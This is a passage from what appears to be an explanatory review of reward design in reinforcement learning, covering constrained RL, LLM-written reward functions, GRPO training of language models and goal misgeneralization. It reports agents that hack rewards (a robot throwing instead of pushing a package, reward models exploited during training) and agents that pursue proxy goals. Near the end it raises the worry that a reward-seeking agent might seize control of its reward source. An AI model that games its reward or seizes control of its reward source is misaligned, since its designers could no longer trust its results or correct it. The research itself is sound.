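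With indicator costs, the designer can also require the opposite behaviour simply by swapping the ones and zeros. Turning a penalty into a bonus would be riskier, because a bonus can give the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

### Five requirements at once

The basic method works poorly when the agent takes a long time to satisfy a requirement, because the multiplier keeps growing. To show this, Roy and colleagues gave an agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had made the updates so large that learning broke down and performance collapsed.

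Their remedy is to make all the weights add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σ exp(zⱼ))

Training now adjusts the numbers zₖ instead of the multipliers. The weight of the main reward, λ₀, is 1 minus the sum of the multipliers. One requirement can still dominate, but no weight can exceed 1, and training stayed stable in the same experiment.

With this change, agents learned the navigation task under each of five requirements separately. The two additional requirements were a speed limit and a limit on time off the ground. When all five applied at once, the agents met them but never reached the goal. They had settled on some trivial behaviour that satisfied the requirements, while almost any attempt to go somewhere violated at least one.

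The way the weights are calculated contributes to this. If a₀ is 0 and five unmet requirements each have z = 3, the main reward receives 1/(1 + 5e³), or about 1% of the total weight. Roy and colleagues therefore added a requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short, the multiplier for this requirement rises along with the others. If this requirement also has z = 3, it receives about 17% of the weight. Agents trained this way eventually reached the goal and met the other five requirements.

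But success is a sparse signal, so they added a "bootstrap constraint". The main reward, which includes the small reward for getting closer to the goal, gets the larger of two weights, its own or that of the success requirement. This gives the agent a strong incentive to make progress while it is still failing, even if it breaks other rules. This version learned much faster. It also worked on a large map with buildings, tunnels and jump pads, where the agent learned to respect four limits within 50 million steps.

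Agents trained with the constrained method needed 10 million steps to meet five requirements on the small map. The search trained 343 agents for 3 million steps each, about a billion steps in total, and found no solution for three requirements. The comparison somewhat favours the constrained method because each agent in the search had less training, but a designer would have had to know which of them to train for longer.

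### What limits leave unsolved

A rising multiplier doesn't help an agent find behaviour it has never tried. If the agent breaks a requirement at every step whatever it does, the penalty is the same for every action, so it gives the agent no information about what to change, much like the unreached reward in the corridor. The normalised weights keep such a requirement from ruining the training run, but most of the weight can still shift from the task to that requirement.

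The limits also apply only on average. An agent that stays out of lava 99% of the time overall may occasionally spend a whole episode in it, and it may break any of the rules during training. Other constrained reinforcement learning methods are designed to keep the agent within its limits while it explores, which matters more for a physical robot than for a video game character. The designer also has to write a detector for each behaviour, which is easy for standing in lava but not for driving considerately.

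*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) brings the indicator costs and normalised multipliers from the 2022 paper, which Girgis co-wrote, to larger models. It adapts GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models. GRPO rescales the combined reward before updating the model, so raising one multiplier also shifts the balance among all the other terms. The adapted version avoids this by rescaling the reward and each cost separately before combining them.

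They used the method to train a model that plans a car's path from camera images, with limits of 1% each on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. On a set of difficult real scenes, its overall driving score rose from 0.65 to 0.77 out of 1. When they used fixed weights instead of limits, every version scored below 0.65, including one whose weights they had tuned to the model's initial weaknesses. But the constrained model still exceeded the 1% limit on leaving the drivable area, doing so in about 7% of these scenes and 17% of a second, synthetic set, although the results were worse still without the limits.

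In his thesis, which includes the 2022 work, Roy says that reward specification has no universal solution and that designers have to choose the tools that suit each application. Limits suit requirements that a designer can express as a frequency and check at each step.

### Language models as reward designers

Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models to do the trial and error. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced that year. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as program code. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the best and gives the model statistics on how each part of the reward behaved. The model then writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) states that rewards from such systems match or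 beat expert-written ones on standard tasks in robot movement and manipulation.

Statistics alone may not show how an agent is completing a task. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, a simulated humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. When trained with a reward produced by Eureka, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The success rate was fine, so the statistics gave the model no reason to change the reward.

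Their own system, called RDA, adds a model that watches videos. It works in rounds:

1. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the box.
2. It writes several reward functions with a term for each subtask, and the system trains an agent on each.
3. The model watches videos of the trained agents, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong.
4. It revises the subtasks and the code of the best reward function, and a new round begins.

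In one round of the package task, the robot leaned on the box with its torso and barely touched it with its hands. In response, the model rewrote the reward to count forward motion only while both hands were touching the box.

Lee and colleagues compared the systems on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as inserting a peg or plugging in a charger. They reported the success rate and an alignment score between 0 and 1 for how closely the robot followed the instruction.

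| Reward | Success rate | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for success only | 17% | 0.28 |
| Dense reward written by people | 74% | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 |
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 |

On four harder humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded 42% of the time, with an alignment score of 0.70. Eureka succeeded slightly more often, but its alignment score was 0.47. Human-written rewards led to 8% success and a score of 0.25.

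The human designers were at a disadvantage here. Lee and colleagues used the benchmarks' human-written dense rewards unchanged, while RDA and Eureka each had five rounds to adapt their rewards to the algorithm and settings used in the comparison. Some of the gap probably reflects this tuning, since Booth and colleagues found that rewards that suit one algorithm often fail with another. The search also takes a lot of computation. Testing four rewards in each of five rounds, with 50 million training steps per agent, takes a billion steps for a single tabletop task. On two tasks that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, RDA succeeded 20% of the time with one reward per round and every time with eight.

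RDA also runs into an old problem with intermediate rewards. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from exploring how to throw it.

### When generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write shaping rewards for 13 tasks, either in one attempt or with up to three revisions. Before each revision, they trained an agent briefly and gave the model the results, along with warnings about likely faults. The table shows how often agents succeeded in six of the nine grid-world tasks.

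| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Search a corridor with a locked room | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Open a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| The same, with the door blocked | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

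Generated rewards helped a great deal in the first two tasks and made little difference when the door was blocked. In the last two tasks, the agent did worse with them than with the sparse reward alone. The human-written rewards also did not improve on the sparse reward in those two tasks.

Results from the single attempts also varied widely. In the first task, some rewards led to almost complete success and others to almost none. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated rewards, with five random starts for each, and estimate that 96% of the variation in success came from differences between the rewards, though the margin of error extends down to 66%.

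They found two common faults. In the first, which they call reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. Randløv and Alstrøm made the same mistake in 1998, and their bicycle went round in circles. The second fault is misunderstanding the program, such as by using the wrong number for an action. It disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave the model a complete description of the actions and data.

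The reason revision helped is less clear. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the success rate and average reward and asked for something better, success in the corridor task fell from 87% to 12%. When they restored a fixed list of common faults but left out the diagnosis of the particular run, success rose to 71%. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the model about common faults, which a designer could do before the first attempt.

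They then gave three models the full description and the list of faults from the start. The largest gain from revision was with Claude Opus 5 in the corridor task, where success rose from 84% to 99.9%. With Haiku, success in the same task fell from 52% to 47%. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each comparison had only ten runs and the results varied widely, so this doesn't show that revision is useless, but a good initial description may make it less necessary.

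In two tasks with simulated running and hopping robots, false warnings of reward hacking led the model to remove parts of the reward that had been working. The system issued a warning whenever an agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. These tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every agent, and the warning appeared in every round. Wang and colleagues replaced this test with one based on whether the return was rising, which stopped the false warnings but did not make the revised rewards reliably better. The hopping robot did best with its original reward and more training time.

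### Who supplies the success test?

Lee and colleagues write the problem their system solves as

R* = arg max S(L(E, R), I)

Here L(E, R) is the policy that a learning algorithm produces in environment E with reward R, and S scores how well that policy follows the instruction I. The search is over reward functions and keeps S fixed, so someone has to supply S beforehand.

For Eureka, S is mainly a success rate, which the simulator computes with a test that the benchmark's designers wrote. That test checked where the package ended up, so throwing the package passed it. Eureka searches over reward functions instead of actions, but it can exploit a gap in S just as an agent exploits a gap in its reward. Trying more candidates makes it more likely to find such a gap.

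RDA replaces most of this test with GPT-5, which scores the videos during the search. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, then rated five videos of each agent to produce the alignment scores that Lee and colleagues report. If both models fail to detect the same things, such as how hard a hand presses on a box, a high score won't reveal it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still imperfect at judging fine visual detail. The separate success rates come from the benchmarks' own tests, but those can't distinguish a push from a throw.

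People also wrote the instructions. The humanoid benchmark had none, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and the robot had to stand behind the package only because they included that requirement. Booth and colleagues could measure success exactly in Hungry Thirsty, but they point out that specifying such a measure is itself a challenge in many real tasks.

One recommendation is to define two rewards, one that states the real task and one tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. A language model can do much of the work of designing the second, because a bad version leads to a low score on the first. If the first reward is wrong, the scores still look good, and someone has to watch the robot to notice the mistake.

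## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers use mathematics and programming problems to train language models by reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answers, either by comparing them with known solutions or by running code against test cases. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the question and the text so far are the state, and each new token is an action. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this an outcome reward, and it is as sparse as the reward at the end of the corridor.

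### Comparing answers to the same question

The best-known training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard, needs a second network of about the same size as the language model to estimate values. That takes a lot of memory, and the estimates are hard to learn when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO uses the average of a group of answers as its baseline instead:

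1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average.
4. It makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. With an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The table shows the result for a group of 16.

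| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method's most influential use. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers to each. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, not on the reasoning in between. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

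### When every answer fails

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the question has no effect on the model. The same happens if all 16 are correct, but then the model has little left to learn from the question.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. The probability that a group of 16 contains no correct answer is

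(1 − 0.001)¹⁶ ≈ 0.984

About 98.4% of the groups are then useless for training. If all 32 questions in a training step were this hard, the model would learn from about one group every two steps. With 1,000 answers per question, 37% of groups would still contain no success, and generating each group would take over 60 times as much compute.

Questions on which every attempt fails are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about 4 billion parameters, could solve fewer than half the problems in a widely used training set of 17,000, even with 32 attempts at each. Longer training does not help with such a question unless the model learns something relevant from other questions.

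### Pretraining as a substitute for exploration

It may seem surprising that training on outcome rewards works at all. A model that chose uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write any particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average, which makes that answer much harder to find by chance than the end of the 20-step corridor.

But the model doesn't start from random behaviour, because pretraining has taught it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text that includes many worked solutions. DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. If it had the same chance on every training question, only about 7% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success.

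Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, regard pretraining as a key difference between language models and game-playing agents, which often start from scratch. Pretraining makes sensible answers likely enough for the algorithm to find some that earn a reward. But they also argue that answers that depart from what the model learned in pretraining are usually nonsense and earn nothing, so training may discourage all such departures, including the few that would have led to a new method.

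An experiment with video models shows how much a model's initial skill matters. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate videos that show the solution to a puzzle. They first trained it on correct solution videos to give it some initial skill, then used a version of GRPO with 16 videos per group. In one comparison, the reward was 1 if the video solved the puzzle and 0 if it didn't.

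| Puzzle | Success before | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% |
| FlowFree (connect coloured dots with paths that fill a grid) | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Zhu and colleagues explain that the model rarely solved a FlowFree puzzle, so most groups contained nothing to learn from. This is probably right, but the average success rate alone doesn't explain it. If the model had a 2.4% chance of solving each puzzle, about 32% of groups would contain at least one success. More likely, the model sometimes solved a few easy puzzles and almost never solved the rest.

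When the model got partial credit, for example for keeping the dots in place and filling more of the grid, its success rate on FlowFree rose to 7.9%. In the maze, its success rate with partial credit was 72.2%, no better than with the simple reward.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If pretraining takes the place of exploration, reinforcement learning may only make a model better at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tested this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k with a large k also includes problems the model rarely solves.

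To estimate it, they generated n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of k answers contains no correct one. With one correct answer out of four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

They compared many pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and image-based geometry problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, over the course of training with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The new problems in the table are 821 others from the same collection.

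| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its average accuracy has risen from 10% to 45%, but the share of problems it can solve in 256 attempts at each has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

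Yue and colleagues found something similar on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of them at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved. Making the trained model's answers more random at test time helped a little but did not close the gap. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than the original at every k.

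Yue and colleagues conclude that current training methods draw out reasoning the original model could already produce. For the models they tested, there is strong evidence that training raises accuracy far more than it widens the range of solvable problems. The evidence that it narrows this range is weaker for short training runs. After 150 steps, models trained with six algorithms had pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems, close to the original model's 69.1%. The decline became clear only later. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that the results of larger runs can't be inferred from these. When they sampled 32 answers per question during training instead of 8, the trained model did better with many attempts, though it still fell behind the original.

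Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) that such experiments end too early and cover too few kinds of task. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of problems and took steps to keep its answers varied. They reported that the trained model outperformed the starting model even when both were allowed many attempts, and solved some problems that the starting model never solved.

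*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Qu and colleagues' results also suggest that training can somewhat widen the range of problems a model solves. After ordinary reinforcement learning on hard problems, the share of problems their model solved within 16 attempts (pass@16) rose from 77% to 81% on the 2025 AIME and from 53% to 64% on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). But 16 attempts are too few to settle the question, since Yue and colleagues' original models often caught up with the trained ones only after many more attempts.

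It is also hard to show that a problem was beyond the original model. Qu and colleagues chose hard problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. When they tested the same model again, it solved 7.4% of those problems within 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will nearly always seem incapable of solving it in tests of this size.

How much the dispute matters in practice depends on whether someone can check the answers. If a program can verify each one, as with code and its test cases, a user can generate 256 answers and keep one that works, so a narrower range is a loss. A user who receives a single answer and can't check it benefits more from a model that is right the first time.

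### Discarding groups and preserving randomness

The simplest response to uninformative groups is to replace them. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a method called dynamic sampling, which keeps sampling questions until it can fill a batch with groups that have both right and wrong answers. Dynamic sampling raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of their changes. But they added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

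Yue and colleagues found that the method had to sample about three to six times as many answers per batch as other algorithms. The DAPO researchers reply that the longest answers take up most of the generation time anyway, and that their model reached the same score in fewer training steps. The method improves training on questions the model can sometimes answer, but it doesn't help with the hardest ones because it discards them.

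Another change in DAPO addresses a loss of randomness. As training makes successful answers more probable, the answers in a group can become nearly identical, and the model stops trying alternatives. This happens partly because GRPO limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28%, which kept the answers more varied and improved the score from 36% to 38%.

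This helps little when the model has no successes to reinforce. Qu and colleagues trained on their hard problems with a much higher limit, and separately with a bonus for random token choices. In both cases, the model's choices became more and more random, but it solved about as few problems as without the changes. Like epsilon-greedy exploration in the corridor, these methods vary single actions, but a long proof needs many good choices in a row.

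They also tried rewarding the model when at least one of several answers was correct, to encourage different approaches, but it could then solve fewer hard problems. If every answer fails, the new reward is still zero. If one succeeds, the wrong answers also get credit, which weakens the signal that distinguishes them from the right one.

### Easier problems and hints

A curriculum of easier problems might teach a model skills that it can combine to solve harder ones. Qu and colleagues tested a simple version by training a model on 256 hard problems mixed with easier ones that it already solved about 30% of the time. Adding an equal number of easier problems lowered the share of hard problems that the trained model solved within 16 attempts from 33% to 24%.

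They attribute this to ray interference, a tendency for training to improve the model first on problems where it already earns reward. Because the same network handles all the problems, changes that help with the easier ones can hold back progress on the rest. In a small demonstration with one hard problem and one unrelated easy problem, the easy one considerably slowed learning on the hard one.

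The result does not rule out curricula that increase in difficulty step by step, since the easier problems stayed in the mixture throughout. Including 1,000 easier problems also helped on the 2025 AIME, where the model's accuracy rose to 62%, compared with 50% after training on hard problems alone. A developer who wants a good average score might accept less progress on the hardest questions.

Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a written solution as a hint. It resembles starting an agent partway along a human demonstration, as Salimans and Chen did in *Montezuma's Revenge*:

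1. Take a problem that the model can't solve and a correct solution to it.
2. Try beginnings of different lengths, and choose the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once.
3. Train on the problem both with and without this hint, in equal numbers, and tell the model to build on the hint when it has one.

The training reinforces only what the model writes itself, not the hint. The table shows the results without hints.

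| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with hints for half | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| The same, with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The hard problems were used in training, so the competition results are a better guide to general ability. On the easier AIME, hints made almost no difference once the mixture included 1,000 easier problems.

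Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint helps the model solve problems without one because the model often goes back over the hint and reworks the early steps, so it also practises on situations it could reach unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, which is consistent with their explanation.

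Hints require a correct solution to every hard problem and extra computation to find the right hint length. The model must also be able to follow instructions and understand the hint, and Qu and colleagues expect the method to fail if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. When they instead trained the model to imitate full solutions, its accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 48% to 34%, apparently because human solutions are written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning.

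### Rewards for intermediate steps

A developer can also reward each step of a solution, which is the language-model counterpart of a dense reward. *DeepSeekMath* does this with a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step. GRPO adjusts these scores by comparing them with the group's average. A token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later steps. A good beginning can therefore earn credit even if the final answer is wrong, and the model can still learn from a group in which every answer is wrong.

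Because the step scores are summed, a model might gain by spreading the same argument over more steps. Five steps that each score 0.5 above average give the first token an advantage of 2.5, and ten such steps give it 5. The agent in the corridor gained in a similar way, by going back and collecting its bonus again.

The scoring network can also be wrong. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to score steps or whole answers on the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*, because it had observed that they were vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs. Retraining them as the language model changed would also have taken a lot of computation. A program that checks answers by fixed rules is harder to exploit, but it usually can't judge a step in a proof.

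Zhu and colleagues could use fixed rules to give partial credit because their puzzles have a simple structure. Even so, when they removed a penalty for straying too far from the original model, the model began to produce implausible videos that satisfied parts of the check. Developers training models for mathematical reasoning thus have to choose between rewarding results and rewarding progress, much as the designers of the block-stacking arm did.

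### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An outcome reward can mislead even when the model earns it often. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019) described this problem several years before reasoning models became common. Its example is a blind agent that must follow written directions through a maze, such as "Right, Up, Up, Right", and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Several routes lead there, but only one follows the directions. An agent that takes another route earns the same reward, although what it has learned will probably fail with new directions.

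Agarwal and Norouzi called a reward underspecified when it does not distinguish accidental from purposeful success. For example, a program that answers questions about a table might be asked which nation won the most silver medals, and pick the right nation by a rule that has nothing to do with silver medals. They trained a second reward to favour the kinds of solution that also worked on questions held back from training. This improved on earlier results by 1.2% and 2.4% on two standard tests.

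Under GRPO, a correct answer raises the probability of every token that came before it, including any mistakes. The effect is strongest on hard questions, since a single success among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.87. Successes on hard questions are also the most likely to be luck. For example, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so if a model finds a valid solution once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise guesses uniformly, about half its correct answers are guesses. DAPO converted the answers in its training set to whole numbers because a program can check these more reliably, but they may also be easier to guess.

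Lucky guesses complicate the measurement of pass@k too. Uniform random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer to an AIME problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that their model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The original model still overtook the trained one on the 18 that remained. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts.

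| Problems | Original model: solved with valid reasoning at least once | Trained model: solved with valid reasoning at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case | 4 of 6 |

Most of these problems were therefore solvable by valid reasoning. But the counts understate how often flawed reasoning earns a reward, because a problem counts as validly solved if even one solution is valid, however many others are flawed. The counts are also too small to determine whether training makes flawed reasoning more or less common.

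Even careful readers can miss such flaws. One of the responses that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning concerns a town of 900 residents who own up to four kinds of item. The residents own 2,024 items in all, 437 people own exactly two kinds and 234 own exactly three. The number x who own all four follows from

2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900

which gives x = 73. The model's response gives the total as 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then subtracts 805 for the people with two or three kinds of item, when it should subtract 905. The two errors cancel, and the response arrives at 73. An outcome reward would have reinforced both.

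A program may also mark a sound argument as wrong because the model reached its length limit before finishing. When the DAPO researchers stopped training on unfinished answers, their model's AIME score rose from 30% to 36%.

An outcome reward also doesn't constrain how a model writes its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, which didn't affect its reward but made the text hard to read. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language when it trained the later R1 model. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

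## Does an agent that earns the reward pursue the intended goal?

A language model can earn an outcome reward with faulty reasoning, because the reward depends only on the final answer. An agent can also collect the full reward throughout training and still have learned to pursue something other than the intended goal. The argument for this is short:

1. Training strengthens behaviour that the agent has tried and that earned reward.
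2. Several goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour.
3. A high reward in training therefore doesn't settle which of those goals the agent has learned.

Suppose there is a lamp at the far end of the 20-step corridor. One agent heads for the lamp, another heads for the end wall, and a third takes the same action wherever it is. All three earn the same return, so training on the reward does not favour any of them. The difference appears only if someone moves the lamp.

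If the designer wanted the agent to reach the lamp, an agent that still heads for the wall shows goal misgeneralization. The boat that circled for points in *CoastRunners* was reward hacking instead. It earned a high reward, so the reward function was at fault. An agent with a misgeneralized goal earns little reward in the new situation, even under the reward function it trained on.

### A coin that was always in the same place

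Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

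The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, so its skills carried over to the new levels even though the goal did not.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to an agent that couldn't see the coin, and their trained agent got the coin somewhat more often. The coin therefore had some influence on the trained agent's behaviour, but not much.

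They also trained a series of agents after placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins at test time, and randomising more reduced it further. This is a small change, considering how little those levels affect the return. With 2% of the levels randomised, an agent that always runs to the end and picks up half the randomly placed coins by accident would earn an average of 9.9 per level. An agent that goes to the coin would earn 10, and a designer watching the return would hardly notice the difference.

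The remedy requires the designer to know what to vary. Moving the coin during training separates the goal "reach the coin" from "reach the end", but not from "reach the round yellow thing". The agent could learn to pursue any feature that always accompanies the goal in training, and a designer may not think of all of them.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training includes occasional counterexamples. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Larger regions improved performance in fully random mazes, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though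 finding the cheese now earned more reward than just going to the corner.

### Goals that the reward leaves open

In another version of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

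This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things. Both goals fit every training episode, so the agent could not have learned which was intended even from a perfectly accurate reward on every training level.

The keys-and-chests experiment is the most instructive of these for a designer who prefers sparse rewards. The agent picked up keys in a maze, each key opened one chest, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it was carrying.

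The agent was never rewarded for picking up keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect them partly because keys appeared more often than rewards and predicted reward well. A designer might therefore leave out intermediate rewards, for fear that the agent will pursue them instead of the goal, and still have the same problem, because the agent may learn an intermediate aim from the sparse reward alone.

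Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations, since otherwise the agent merely becomes incompetent. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterward. Most real tasks meet both conditions, but the agent may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on what the network and the training algorithm learn most easily, and the experiments don't provide a way to predict that.

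### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

One might object that a program has no goals and that "the agent wants to reach the end" is only a manner of speaking. Langosco and colleagues offer a definition that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that someone has observed. Either the agent was acting so as to achieve some goal, or it was following a fixed rule without any goal:

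p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible fixed rules d. The weight η is how plausible each R or d was beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the reward-function explanation than under the fixed-rule explanation.

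They tested the definition in a grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means the explanation fits better.

| Behaviour | Acting towards a goal, −log p | Following a fixed rule, −log p | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
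| Gets stuck when the starting point changes | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition separates an agent that goes to the wrong place from one that has stopped working. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that its practical use is limited, because someone has to list the possible goals in advance and the sums soon become too large to compute.

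An agent that seems to pursue one goal may not contain a single representation of it. The CoinRun agent had a policy that chose actions and a value network, or critic, that estimated future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the policy kept moving the agent right, through the wall, all 114 times the agent reached it. The policy had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, rather than either learning to seek the coin.

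### Is reward what a trained agent seeks?

An agent might also learn to pursue the reward itself. Researchers worried about this possibility long before language models, because an agent that cares only about its reward would have a reason to take control of whatever produces that reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this outcome doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, though many people treat it as if it did.

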